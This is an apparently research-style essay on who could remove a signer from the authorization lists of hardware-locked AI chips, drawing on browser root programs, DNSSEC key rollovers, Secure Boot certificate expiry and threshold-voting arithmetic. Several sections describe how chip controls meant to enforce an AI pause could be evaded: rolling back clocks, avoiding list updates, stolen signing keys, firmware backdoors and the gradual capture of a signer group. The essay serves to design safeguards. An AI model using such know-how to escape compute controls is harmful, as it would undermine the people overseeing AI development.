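Kazakhstan's government tried to get its root onto people's devices without going through a root program. In July 2019, internet providers told customers to install a "national security certificate". Browsers normally accept a root the user has installed, because employers use such roots on their own computers. Chrome also skips its pinning check for user-installed roots, so the warning that exposed DigiNotar would not have appeared.

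This let the state read the traffic of people who complied. Researchers at Censored Planet, a University of Michigan project, found that the government was intercepting connections to 37 domains, including Google and Facebook. The government stopped the interception in early August and called it a test.

Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate on 21 August to protect users from interception, including users who had installed it. The operation had already stopped two weeks earlier, but the block prevented the government from resuming it with the same certificate in their browsers. The government tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, and the three companies, joined by Microsoft, blocked that one too. Kazakhstan had no widely used browser of its own to fall back on.

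### Russia's replacement for Western signers

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions led Western CAs to stop serving some Russian organisations, including large banks. In March, Russia's digital ministry set up its own root CA and offered free replacement certificates.

The main Western browsers did not add the Russian root, but the Russian internet company Yandex accepted it in its browser. Chrome and Firefox users had to install the root by hand or see a warning. The root was therefore a partial way round the sanctions. It worked for Russians willing to change their software but was of little use to a business with foreign visitors.

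The new root also gave the state a possible means of intercepting traffic. In NANOG's *Russia attempts mandating installation of root CA on clients for TLS MITM*, a discussion among network operators, one participant argued that a government could require its root on every new device sold. As people replaced their old devices over several years, the government would become able to intercept a significant share of traffic. This argument is not evidence that Russia has done so.

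### China's separate lists

Chinese companies have since built root programs of their own. The browser maker Qihoo 360 started one in December 2018. According to 360's *信创SM2根证书计划*, a plan for roots that use Chinese cryptography, the program had accepted 63 roots from 18 CAs. These CAs had to follow the CA/Browser Forum's rules and pass the usual international audits.

The plan was to add roots for SM2, a Chinese signature algorithm, under a different system, in which the Chinese state licenses the CAs and international audits are optional. 360 would first include these roots in a version of its browser for domestic computer systems and in operating systems from three Chinese partners.

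Zotrus makes another Chinese browser, and its root program policy (Zotrus, 2022) normally requires a CA that issues SM2 website certificates to hold licences from two government bodies. Zotrus can make exceptions for a CA that passes a yearly WebTrust audit and already has a root accepted by Microsoft, Mozilla, Google or Apple. Where the licences are compulsory, the government can force a removal by withdrawing one, while a decision by Google to distrust the same CA would have no direct effect.

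Outside such systems, most software relies on Western root programs. *Tracing Your Roots*, a survey of browsers, operating systems and other software, found that nearly all of them ultimately took their roots from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla's NSS. Browser makers could therefore refuse a state's signer for their own users almost everywhere, but they could not stop a state from keeping that signer in software it controlled. In the eMudhra incident, for example, India's government could investigate, but the browsers had already blocked the weak keys.

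### States that buy AI chips and states that make them

No state has yet had to obtain chip authorizations, so applying these cases to AI chips is inference. A state that only bought chips would probably be in a weaker position than Kazakhstan or Russia. Kazakhs could install their government's root certificate by hand, and Russians could download a different browser. The owner of a chip with locked firmware could add a signer only if the manufacturer approved the change, perhaps on the orders of the manufacturer's own government, or if someone defeated the chip's protections.

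Losing access to authorizations would also be much worse than losing a certificate, because the chips would stop working. A government that feared this might refuse to buy such chips, stockpile older ones that need no authorization, or pay for domestic production.

A country that buys many chips could instead copy the EU and require chips sold there to accept its own signer. If a signature from any one accepted signer were enough, the new signer could keep chips running through a pause that all the others supported. Under Buterin's unanimity rule, it could instead stop chips from running by withholding its signature, and a law that let the government insist on keeping its signer would protect that signer from removal. The two-certificate design for QWACs suggests a safer concession: chips would record the state's approval but not use it to decide whether to run.

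A state that made its own chips and wrote their firmware could choose its own signers, much as China does for SM2. Other countries could refuse to accept those signers on their chips, but refusal would achieve far less than it does on the web. When Firefox rejects a state's certificate, it protects its users. If American chips rejected a Chinese key holder, Chinese chips would keep running, and a pause has to cover those chips too. For that, China would have to agree to use the common signers, and inspectors would have to check that its chips depended on them.

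## How could AI chips drop one signer and accept another?

To remove an AI key holder, someone would have to change the list of accepted public keys in every chip the scheme covers. This might go as fast as blocking eMudhra's keys did in browsers, or as slowly as it did in other software, depending partly on where the chip's designers put the list.

### Where a chip could keep its list

The simplest place to store the list of accepted signers is read-only memory, whose contents the manufacturer fixes when it makes the chip. Nobody could change the list afterward, which prevents tampering but also means that a stolen key would stay valid for as long as the chip worked. If the chip also needed a signature from every signer on the list, as in Buterin's scheme, it would stop for good if any one of them lost its key.

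One-time fuses are more flexible. Each fuse stores one bit, which the chip can switch from 0 to 1 but never back. Because fuses take up space, a designer would probably store a 256-bit fingerprint of each public key instead of the key itself. The full key could arrive with the signature, and the chip would check it against the fingerprint. Storing eight fingerprints would take 2,048 fuses, and marking keys as cancelled would take eight more.

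The chip would drop a signer by burning that signer's cancellation fuse, and the owner couldn't undo this by reinstalling old software. Adding a signer would use up a spare slot, so a chip with eight slots and three signers could add only five more in its lifetime. Burning a fuse by mistake is also permanent. Anyone who could forge the command to cancel signers' keys could disable every chip that received it.

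Updatable firmware can hold a list of signers of any length, and the manufacturer can change the list as often as needed. But the owner may refuse the update. The owner may also install it and later restore the old version, unless fuses record the oldest version the chip may run. Whoever signs the firmware, normally the manufacturer, can also rewrite the list. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature with a key stored in read-only memory or fuses, so there is always at least one key that an ordinary firmware update can't change.

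A practical design would probably keep the list in updatable memory and use fuses to count the changes, so that an owner couldn't restore an earlier list.

### What weekly expiry can and can't do

If authorizations expired weekly, the key holders would not have to deal with years of old signatures, which complicated WoSign's removal. But the signing key would not expire with them, so a thief who copied it could sign new authorizations every week until the chips stopped accepting that key.

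Expiry also depends on the chip's clock. An owner who could set the clock back to week 40 could keep reusing that week's authorization. The chip could reject any week earlier than the latest one it had accepted, but this wouldn't help if the owner froze the clock. The clock would need its own battery and protection against tampering. Licences that run out after a fixed number of operations avoid the problem, because the chip only has to count operations, not keep time.

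Weekly expiry does help with owners who avoid updates. Suppose list 1 contains three bodies, A, B and C, and a thief has C's key. List 2 replaces C with D. If A, B and D sign the message "list 2, week 42", a chip that still has list 1 will reject it and stop within a week. Its owner has to install list 2 to get it running again.

That message must include the list number. If it said only "week 42", the signatures from A and B would count under both lists. The thief could then add a signature made with C's key, and an outdated chip would keep running even if D had refused to sign because it wanted a pause.

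### How many signers have to fail?

Under a k-of-n threshold rule, a chip runs if at least k of the n signers have signed. It therefore takes k bad signers to keep chips running when they should stop (wrongful permission). Chips can run without n − k of the signatures, so it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop them when they should run (wrongful halt). Because k and n − k + 1 add up to n + 1, changing k to protect better against one error weakens protection against the other, unless the number of signers also changes.

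Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. Under 3-of-3, wrongful permission requires all three to fail, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. A wrongful halt requires only one failure, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, either error requires at least two signers to fail. The chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%. Adding the 0.0125% chance that all three fail gives a total of 0.725%. The other figures below are calculated the same way.

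| Rule | Bad signers needed for wrongful permission | Refusals needed for wrongful halt | Chance of wrongful permission | Chance of wrongful halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 2-of-2 (either of the above after one removal) | 2 | 1 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 0.0033% | 0.0033% |
| 5-of-8 (5-of-9 after one removal) | 5 | 4 | 0.0015% | 0.037% |

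Removing one signer turns a 3-of-3 rule into 2-of-2 only if the new list also lowers the threshold. Otherwise the chips would still require a third signature, which nobody could supply.

The table shows why a small group needs to replace a lost member quickly. When a 2-of-3 group loses a member, the chance of a wrongful halt rises from under 1% to almost 10%. A group of nine could take months to replace a member without much risk.

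Removing a signer without replacing it also solves only one of the two problems. While a stolen key is on a 2-of-3 list, one more bad signer is enough for wrongful permission, and removing the key raises that number back to two. But removing a signer that refuses to sign does not help by itself, because one more refusal would still stop the chips.

The 5% figure is invented, and a real signer would not be equally likely to fail in both ways. A broken signing device can only cause refusals, while a thief who copies a key can approve things but can't stop the rightful owner from signing.

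The assumption of independence is even more doubtful. The three bodies might buy the same model of hardware module, use the same signature algorithm or depend on money from the same government. At eMudhra, one script error produced eight weak keys. WoSign and StartCom looked like separate companies, but one owned the other.

Even a small risk shared by all the signers can account for nearly all of the chance of wrongful permission. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a common flaw exposes every signer's key. The chance of wrongful permission under 3-of-3 rises from 0.0125% to about 1.01%, roughly 80 times higher. Under 5-of-9 it rises to about 1.00%, so the six extra signers barely reduce the risk. It would be better to have a few signers with different equipment, in countries that have no authority over one another.

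### Who signs the new list?

A chip needs some way to tell a genuine new list from a forged one. The Update Framework, an open design for distributing software updates, deals with this problem and assumes that thieves will sooner or later get some of the signing keys. Its most important file lists the accepted keys and says how many of them must sign. Suppose a program has version 4 of this file and receives version 5. It accepts version 5 only if:

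- its number is exactly one higher,
- enough of the keys in version 4 have signed it, and
- enough of the keys in version 5 have signed it too.

The signatures from the old keys show that the existing signers approved the change, and those from the new keys show that the new list can work. A list with a mistyped key or a lost private key could leave every machine waiting for signatures that never came. An AI chip scheme should also require every new signer to sign, because under a 2-of-3 rule a faulty third key could go unnoticed. This test would catch a public key that didn't match the signer's private key, which is probably what went wrong with eMudhra's revocation lists in 2025. It would miss a weak key, because a weak key still produces valid signatures.

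A machine that has missed several changes installs them in order, using each version to verify the next. A chip that spent two years in a warehouse could catch up in the same way, but it would still trust the old signers when it left storage. Anyone who had collected enough retired keys could give it a false list of signers, so signers should destroy their old keys. A signer removed for dishonesty might keep its key, but that key alone would not be enough to make the chip accept a false list.

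If the unanimity rule also applied to changing the list of signers, C would have to approve its own removal. The Update Framework allows different signature thresholds for different jobs, so chips could require all three signatures to run but only two to change the list.

But that fix would let A and B use their two votes to replace C with an accomplice and then supply all three signatures. Wrongful permission would in effect take only two bad signers, the number needed to change the list, and on the earlier assumptions its chance would rise from 0.0125% to 0.725%.

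Preparing successor keys in advance can close most of this gap. While they still trusted one another, A, B and C could agree on a reserve body, D, and have the manufacturer install D's key in every chip but leave it inactive. Two signatures would then be enough to replace C with D, but not to bring in anyone else. If A and B were dishonest, they would still need D's help. Adding a body whose key was not already in the chips would require all three signatures, or a long public waiting period in which others could object.

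Each body could also keep a spare key in a different vault. If thieves copied C's main key but C was honest, the chips could switch to the spare and C would remain a signer.

### Removing one of three key holders

With Buterin's three bodies, a reserve and two-signature list changes, a removal could work like this.

1. In week 40, investigators find that someone has copied C's key, and C can no longer be sure of its spare either. A and B sign list 2, which cancels C's keys and activates D's. D signs it as well.
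2. The bodies publish list 2 in the public log, and data centre operators load it into their chips. Each chip checks the number and the signatures, saves the list and burns a fuse that rules out a return to list 1.
3. For week 41 the bodies issue two authorizations. A, B and C sign one for chips that still have list 1, and A, B and D sign one for chips that have list 2.
4. From week 42, A and B sign only for list 2. Any chip that missed the change stops, but it can still load list 2 and restart.
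5. A, B and D choose a new reserve body and add its key in list 3.

The overlap in step 3 gives operators time to deal with faults, but during that week the thief could supply C's signature, so C could not pause the older chips. If C were hostile rather than robbed, it would refuse to sign in week 41, and the older chips would stop a week earlier.

Step 4 works only if a stopped chip can still check and install a list. If the lock that stops the chip from computing also blocked list updates, a chip that missed one deadline would be permanently unusable.

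The procedure fails if two of the three bodies become untrustworthy at the same time. Those two could not appoint an accomplice, but the one honest body could not remove them either. Only the manufacturer could then remove them, by issuing new firmware that rewrites the list, so in this case its power to do so would look like a safeguard.

### How the internet changed its root key

The system that translates names such as bank.example into network addresses has its own chain of signatures. The root key at the top of the chain belongs to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. Internet providers and others run resolvers, servers that look up addresses for users. Some resolvers check the signatures, for which they need a built-in copy of the root's public key. A resolver with the wrong copy can't look up any names, which leaves the people who rely on it practically offline.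 In this respect, a resolver resembles an AI chip more than a browser does.

When ICANN replaces the root key, it publishes the new key signed with the old one. A resolver that follows the standard procedure accepts the new key only after seeing it consistently for 30 days, so that a thief with the old key can't install a new one immediately.

ICANN planned to replace the root key for the first time on 11 October 2017 but postponed the change two weeks beforehand, according to *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). Some resolvers had begun to report which keys they accepted, and about 8% of them still accepted only the old key after the 30 days were over. Only around 1,300 addresses a day were sending these reports, so nobody could tell how many users were at risk.

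The share of reports listing only the old key then climbed to 20%, according to *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018), before it began falling in May 2018. Müller and colleagues traced much of the rise to one VPN app, which contained a file with just the old key. They contacted the company in April 2018, and these reports dropped sharply after the company updated its desktop software. ICANN went ahead with the key change on 11 October 2018, exactly a year late.

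In the worst forecasts, up to 13% of internet users would lose access. Huston estimated from test lookups hidden in online advertisements that 0.2 to 0.3% did, which was below the 0.5% at which the planners would have considered reversing the change. He found 35 networks with a suspicious drop in users, though he couldn't confirm the cause in each. Three of them seem to have stopped checking signatures altogether to restore service. The best-known failure was at Eir, an Irish internet provider, where the number of advertisements shown fell by more than half on 13 October.

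Resolver failures were more common than user outages. Of the 35,719 resolvers Müller and colleagues observed, 970 (2.7%) began failing in the 56 hours after the change, and another 747 stopped checking signatures. Some of these resolvers may have had unrelated problems, but 359 showed a jump in requests for the root's keys, a clear sign of a wrong key. Of these, 218 recovered within an hour, 138 took longer, typically more than 39 hours, and three had not recovered when the observations ended.

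Users did better because many had a second resolver to fall back on. An AI chip would have no fallback, so the 2.7% is a closer guide than the 0.2 to 0.3%. The 2.7% may be too low, since the total included resolvers that had never checked signatures and so couldn't fail. But data centre operators would have much more to lose than a small internet provider, and could test the new list on a few chips first.

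ICANN could wait a year because nobody had stolen the old key. If someone had, ICANN would have had to choose between leaving the stolen key in use and cutting off an unknown number of people. AI key holders would face the same choice if they couldn't tell which chips had the new list. They could avoid it by having each chip send a signed report of its list number, which would be far more reliable than the anonymous reports ICANN had.

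### The old key comes back

The most surprising problem came after the switch, when ICANN marked the old key as revoked on 11 January 2019. Resolvers with outdated keys began sending far more requests to two of the 13 root servers. Requests to the two for the root's keys rose from about 15 million a day before the change to more than a billion a day by March, about 7% of all their traffic. The surge ended when ICANN removed the old key from its published set on 22 March. Müller and colleagues suspected bugs in BIND, a widely used resolver program.

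Then the old key began to reappear, because software makers were still shipping it. For example, a current version of the Linux system Ubuntu came with both keys. By the end of July 2019, almost 39% of the resolvers sending reports listed the old key. A resolver needed to see the revocation for 30 days before deleting the old key, so any machine installed after 20 February 2019 had started too late to delete it.

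This was harmless only because ICANN had retired the key on schedule and was destroying every copy. The researchers warned that the same practice would not be enough for a stolen key, and advised ICANN to keep publishing a revocation until machines had dropped the key. AI chips made before a removal but switched on after it would pose the same danger. The key holders would have to keep every past list available for as long as such chips might be switched on.

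### The second change, in October 2026

ICANN meant to replace the root key again in 2021, according to a timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. But the pandemic kept the people who must attend key ceremonies from travelling. ICANN made a successor key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware modules were reaching the end of their life. It generated another in April 2024.

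The dates below come from Müller and colleagues, IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, and the schedule in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root key.

| Step | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN generates the new key | 27 October 2016 | 26 April 2024 |
| Resolvers can start to learn it | 11 July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| The new key takes over | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
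| ICANN revokes the old key | 11 January 2019 | 11 January 2027 (planned) |
| ICANN begins deleting the old key | 16 May 2019 | 29 April 2027 (planned) |

This time resolvers had 21 months to start accepting the new key, rather than the three months originally planned for 2017. In July 2026, ICANN said that more than 95% of the resolvers sending reports had accepted it. The switch took place on the planned day. Four days later ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned, though it was assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain.

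The two changes suggest that machines can replace a built-in key with few failures if the old signer cooperates and everyone has more than a year. They are much weaker evidence about removing a bad signer quickly. ICANN was replacing one of its own keys with another, and it used only the old key to introduce the new one. A thief with the old key could introduce a false successor in the same way if nobody stopped it for 30 days. The two sets of signatures in The Update Framework would not prevent this, because a thief who held the only old key could also sign with the false successor. Protection against this requires several signers.

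Müller and colleagues recommended that the root system always have a spare key, which would better prepare it for an emergency. They pointed out that the one-year delay had already tested this by accident, since resolvers carried the unused new key throughout without trouble. The next successor key is due in April 2027, the day after ICANN starts deleting the old key. Until resolvers learn the successor, ICANN will have no spare that they accept.

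ICANN could easily abandon its 2023 key because it had not yet asked resolver operators to trust it. But a manufacturer that had already burned such a key into a million chips would have used up one slot in each.

### Expiring keys in PCs

Secure Boot, a check that most Windows PCs perform at startup, is closer to AI chips in another way, because its list of accepted signers is in the machine's own firmware. The PC runs startup software only if a signer on the list has approved it. Microsoft's certificates on that list date from 2011 and expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026, according to Notebookcheck. Microsoft created replacements in 2023 and had to get them into existing PCs.

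The PC maker uses a platform key to approve changes to a second set of keys, whose holders can approve changes to the lists of accepted and blocked signers. The certificate that expired on 24 June belonged to the second set, so Microsoft needed the PC makers' help to replace it, even though Microsoft supplied the operating system and the update service.

Microsoft said in February, in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), that most devices would get the new certificates automatically but some would need extra steps. On 13 July, 19 days after the first certificate expired, Collins (2026) reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that Microsoft had held back an update on Windows 11 PCs because it failed on some devices. Some older PCs may never receive the new certificate because their makers no longer supply updates. It is unclear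 how many PCs missed the change, so there is no Secure Boot failure rate to compare with the 2.7% of resolvers.

AI chips could be left without updates in the same way if their manufacturer went bankrupt or stopped supporting an old model. That is a reason to let the key holders sign new lists of accepted signers themselves, so that chips could accept a change without new firmware.

A PC that misses the deadline is still expected to start, but according to Microsoft it can no longer receive security updates for its startup software. The fact that PCs keep starting probably explains why the first expiry dates passed without mass failures. AI chips would have to stop running if their list was outdated, because otherwise an owner could escape a pause by avoiding the update. A failed update would then stop a chip from running, so chip operators would need more rehearsal than PC users got.

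The next deadline affects Windows Update itself, which uses certificates to confirm that a PC has reached a genuine Microsoft server. A set of these will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*. Regular monthly updates will prepare most devices, but some Windows versions will need work by IT staff. A PC that misses the change could lose access to the service that would have delivered the fix. To avoid this problem, a data centre should be able to load a new signer list from a USB stick, and the chip should rely only on the signatures, not on where the file came from.

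## Who should hold the power to remove an AI key holder?

On the web, whoever ships the root store has the final say on which signers are trusted. For AI chips, that power would belong to the company that signs the firmware. For most of the world's AI chips, that company is Nvidia, and the US government is best placed to give it orders.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the key that signs chip licences is the governing authority. If so, whoever can replace that key has even more authority. Published designs for AI chips cover who should approve new rules but rarely how to remove an approver, so any answer is mostly an inference from their voting rules and the web's experience with certificate authorities.

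### Who could change the list today

Voronoi's *Ranked* compares AI chip shipments in the last quarter of 2025 by computing power, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s, about 65.5% of the total for the five makers covered. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. The four American companies together shipped about 97% of that total.

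Nvidia's lead may have shrunk since. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. A removal that applied only to Nvidia's chips would therefore miss a large number of AI chips.

No list of AI key holders exists yet, but the US government already decides where many AI chips may go. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the three chip measures proposed for the annual defence bill for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the measures needed before joining the bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One measure would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The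 government currently allows sales of the older H200 case by case.

These measures concern sales and smuggling, and none would create a key holder. A bill that Representative Bill Foster once planned came closer to doing so. Reuters reported that it would direct US regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. A chip that won't start without a licence needs a way to verify the licence's issuer, and under a US law, a US agency would presumably choose that issuer.

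Nvidia has commercial reasons to resist, because many customers would call a weekly authorization a kill switch, no matter who held the keys. When Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data centres, it said its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

### Where the comparison with the web breaks down

A website can replace its CA within hours, so removing a CA only changes where sites get their certificates. When Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust, site owners could buy from a competitor or get a free certificate from Let's Encrypt. Under Buterin's unanimity rule, a required AI key holder can't be replaced unless somebody has prepared a substitute. Even if the chips stop requiring its signature so that they can keep running, its removal changes who controls them, because only two of the original three bodies can still call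 a pause.

Chips are also much harder to switch than browsers. A data centre operator who dislikes Nvidia's list would have to replace the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, and their owners would not scrap them over a disputed removal. One advantage of having so few makers is that an agreement among five companies would cover nearly all new AI chips.

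The most important difference between browser makers and chipmakers is probably what their customers want. A browser maker that removes a bad CA pleases its users, who are the people at risk. A chipmaker would have no such incentive, since its customers may want the lock to fail during a pause, and the people at risk from dangerous AI mostly don't buy its chips.

Chip owners would still help expose one kind of misconduct, because they would complain loudly if a key holder refused to sign for no good reason. But they would have little reason to report a key holder that secretly signed for them.

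Browsers accept roughly a hundred CAs, so they can usually do without any one of them. If there were only three AI key holders, each would be harder to do without, and whoever had the power to remove them would be tempted to overlook their faults.

Removals would also be rare, which would make them harder to do well. Browser makers learned from DigiNotar to look for cross-signed certificates, and from WoSign not to rely on dates the CA had written. A scheme with three signers might face its first removal during its first pause. Its members would need to agree on the procedure and rehearse it long before then.

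### The chipmaker alone

Leaving removal to the chipmaker would require no new institution. Nvidia already signs its firmware and employs people who understand it, so it could respond to a stolen key about as fast as Google and Mozilla responded to eMudhra. If two of three key holders became corrupt, Nvidia could also remove them, which the one honest key holder could not do.

The chipmaker would be more likely to abuse this power through favouritism than through random removals. A long pause would reduce demand for chips, so Nvidia might quickly find a technical reason to drop a key holder that refused to sign, but act slowly against one that had signed during a pause. Google's conflict of interest would be worse. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Google presumably controls the firmware on those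 chips, so it would choose the key holders that could shut down its own data centres.

An attacker who controlled the chipmaker wouldn't need to remove any key holder, because new firmware could skip the authorization check. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* describes two ways to get such firmware: stealing the firmware key, or getting an employee to add a backdoor or make a modified version. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers the case where a chip designer abuses its authority to sign updates, and concludes that a secure way to revoke its key seems necessary. That would help, but it would give final control to whoever could revoke the chipmaker's key, and someone would still have to decide who that should be.

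Two rival blocs of countries could share the power to remove a key holder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with two security processors, one designed and built by each bloc. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then change the list of signers on its own. But either could probably stop the chips by making its own processor give a different output, and the processors would still need a tamper-resistant enclosure that both blocs trusted.

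Governments could also rely less on the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes adding monitoring equipment to existing hardware at guarded, inspected sites. The two sides would not need a chip that both trusted, so the chipmaker's key would matter much less. However, monitoring can reveal a violation but doesn't automatically stop the chips.

### The chipmaker's home government

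A government can do some things that a chipmaker can't. Its intelligence services might discover that someone had stolen a key, and it could order all the chipmakers in its territory to remove the key holder at once. The key holder could also challenge the order in court, whereas Google gave Entrust no comparable way to appeal. Since American companies design nearly all the leading chips, a US order would reach most of the world's new AI computing power.

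If the government controlled the list of signers, it could protect its own military and companies, which Buterin's identical signatures are meant to prevent. It could order a firmware update, only for domestic chips, that removed the signer calling for a pause. Domestic chips would then run while foreign ones stayed off, without anyone forging a signature.

Other countries would expect this, and some could buy elsewhere. In China, Nvidia's share of the market for data centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). These figures show that China, the largest country outside Washington's reach, has another supplier. They don't measure distrust of American signers, because American export limits and Chinese industrial policy probably explain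 much of the change.

If a corrupt faction took over the home government, the country's citizens could turn to courts and elections, but both are slow compared with chip authorizations that are signed every week. Foreign chip owners would have even fewer options. They could stop buying the chips or try to break the locks on the ones they had.

### The remaining key holders by vote

The key holders could also vote to remove one another. They would watch each other's work more closely than anyone else would, and they would already be meeting a weekly deadline, so they could act quickly. The chips could count their votes directly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a processor that accepts an update only if enough different approvers have signed it, and suggests requiring more signatures for bigger changes.

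Aarne and Petrie apply this idea to states and prefer requiring every approver to sign new rules. They point out that under majority voting, several states could join forces against another, for example by slowing down the type of chip it mainly uses. They therefore expect any major state to demand a veto, or enough votes to amount to one. They don't discuss removing an approver, but a state that insists on a veto over new rules would probably not accept a system that lets the others vote it off the list.

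Members can't all have a veto over removals, because the accused would use theirs. The nearest workable rule is that all the other members must agree. In a group of nine, removal would take eight votes, so a single ally could protect a dishonest member. With three members it would take two votes, so any two could expel the third.

Two key holders would be most tempted to expel the third when it wanted a pause and they did not. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger with three blocs of states. If any extension of the current rules needs two signatures, two blocs can refuse to sign until the third gives them what they want. Two key holders could use the threat of expulsion in much the same way, and they might never have to carry it out.

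Voting works well against one captured member, since the others can outvote it, but it doesn't protect against a captured majority, which no one outside the group could overrule.

### A separate body formed by treaty

A treaty body would neither sell chips nor sign the weekly message, so it would have less to gain from a particular decision. It could employ investigators, hear the accused and publish its reasons. Aarne and Petrie think an international system of secure chips would eventually need a common body anyway, to set the hardware standard, oversee production and keep a register of chips and data centres. That body could also judge key holders, but it should use a separate panel, because its own inspectors might be witnesses.

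The most likely failing of a panel appointed by governments would be inaction, because each government would want to protect the key holder it trusted most. If every government had a veto, the panel might never remove anyone. The panel would also be slow by default. Mozilla blocked eMudhra's weak keys on a Saturday evening, when diplomats are not usually on call.

The treaty body would need its own signing key to change the list, and the chips would have no way to verify that the panel had really met. *Resourced Authority* suggests several ways to protect a licensing key, including splitting control among representatives of the parties. That would suit a treaty body too, because a thief or a hostile government would have to compromise several people in different countries.

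A captured treaty body could replace honest signers with accomplices until it controlled the whole list, even though it could not authorize chips itself. The treaty should therefore limit how often the body can act and whom it can appoint.

### Data centre operators choosing among lists

Several organisations could each publish a list of trusted signers, and each data centre could choose one. The web works roughly this way for people who choose their own browser. If the publisher of one list became corrupt, operators could switch to another list without waiting for a government or a chipmaker, which is an easier escape than any other arrangement offers.

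A pause would fail if chip operators could easily switch to a different list of trusted signers. They would have every reason to choose the list whose signers were least likely to stop them, and list publishers would compete by being lenient. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies could therefore take most of the world's AI computing power out of a pause by switching lists.

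A limited version might work, in which operators could add signers to the required list but never remove one. For example, a hospital group could require the consent of its own safety board, but it still couldn't ignore a refusal from any other required signer. An added signer could stop only the chips of operators who had chosen it.

None of the five arrangements looks safe alone. The most promising combination would let the key holders suspend one another quickly, give the final decision to a treaty body and require chipmakers to carry it out. Chipmakers could still refuse or cheat, so updates to the relevant firmware should also need the key holders' signatures. Governments would have to require this by law, because no chipmaker has an obvious reason to give up control of its firmware.

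### Capturing the system one removal at a time

Suppose there are nine key holders, four of whom secretly work together. Chips run with signatures from more than half of the key holders, and removing a key holder takes the votes of more than half of those still on the list. The accused counts toward that total but can't vote.

At first the four can do nothing alone, because signing and removing both take five. But sooner or later one of the other five will make a real mistake, such as losing a backup key or reporting an incident late. The four call for its removal and persuade one honest body to agree. Eight bodies are left, and a majority is still five, so the four need one honest vote for the next removal too. That leaves seven, and a majority of seven is four. The four can now authorize chips during a pause and expel the last three honest bodies at any time.

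Each of the two decisive votes could have been reasonable on its own. The honest bodies would have noticed the danger only if they had looked at how each removal changed the balance.

Requiring two-thirds of the votes delays the takeover by only one removal. The table shows how many honest votes the four would need at each stage.

| Key holders left | More than half must agree | Two-thirds must agree | Six must always agree |
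|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Removal impossible |

The last column shows the solution, which is to keep the number of votes needed for a removal at six however short the list becomes. The four then always need two honest bodies to vote with them. Once only six key holders are left, only five can vote, so removals stop. The number of signatures needed to run the chips must also stay at five, or the four could take control of the chips without controlling removals.

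This protection also means that if one of the four is caught cheating, its three allies can block its removal, because the honest bodies' five votes are not enough. A treaty body with the final say could break that deadlock, which is another reason to involve one.

A fixed number of votes is not enough if the group can influence who fills the empty seat. If the honest bodies accept a newcomer that the four secretly control, the group will hold five seats after a single removal. StartCom, for example, looked independent for months after WoSign bought it. The successor should therefore come from a reserve list that all nine agreed on in advance. No second removal should start until the successor has taken its seat. An attacker could still try to corrupt the reserves, but would have to do so before knowing when one would be needed.

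The group might also try to change the removal rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that an update can change who approves later updates and how many votes they need. If an ordinary majority could pass such an update, the four would need one honest vote to lower the threshold, and they might get it by including the change in a long, dull package of others. Changing the removal rule should take more votes than a removal does.

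Aarne and Petrie, who discuss binding future rules in this way, think it would be hard to write a precise technical ban on, say, rules that disadvantage a particular state. A limit on removals would be much simpler, because the chip would only have to compare two lists. It could reject a new list if more than one key had changed, the incoming key was not a reserve, or the last change was too recent. These checks would have to be in permanent memory or in firmware that the chipmaker could not replace alone.

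Capture could also work in the opposite direction. Aarne and Petrie describe a licensing scheme in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough to keep chips running, so switching off anyone's chips requires all of those states to agree. Each removal would reduce the number of states that must agree, and if only one were left, it could switch off everyone's chips by itself. Filling each seat before the next removal would prevent this too.

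### When is refusing to sign misconduct?

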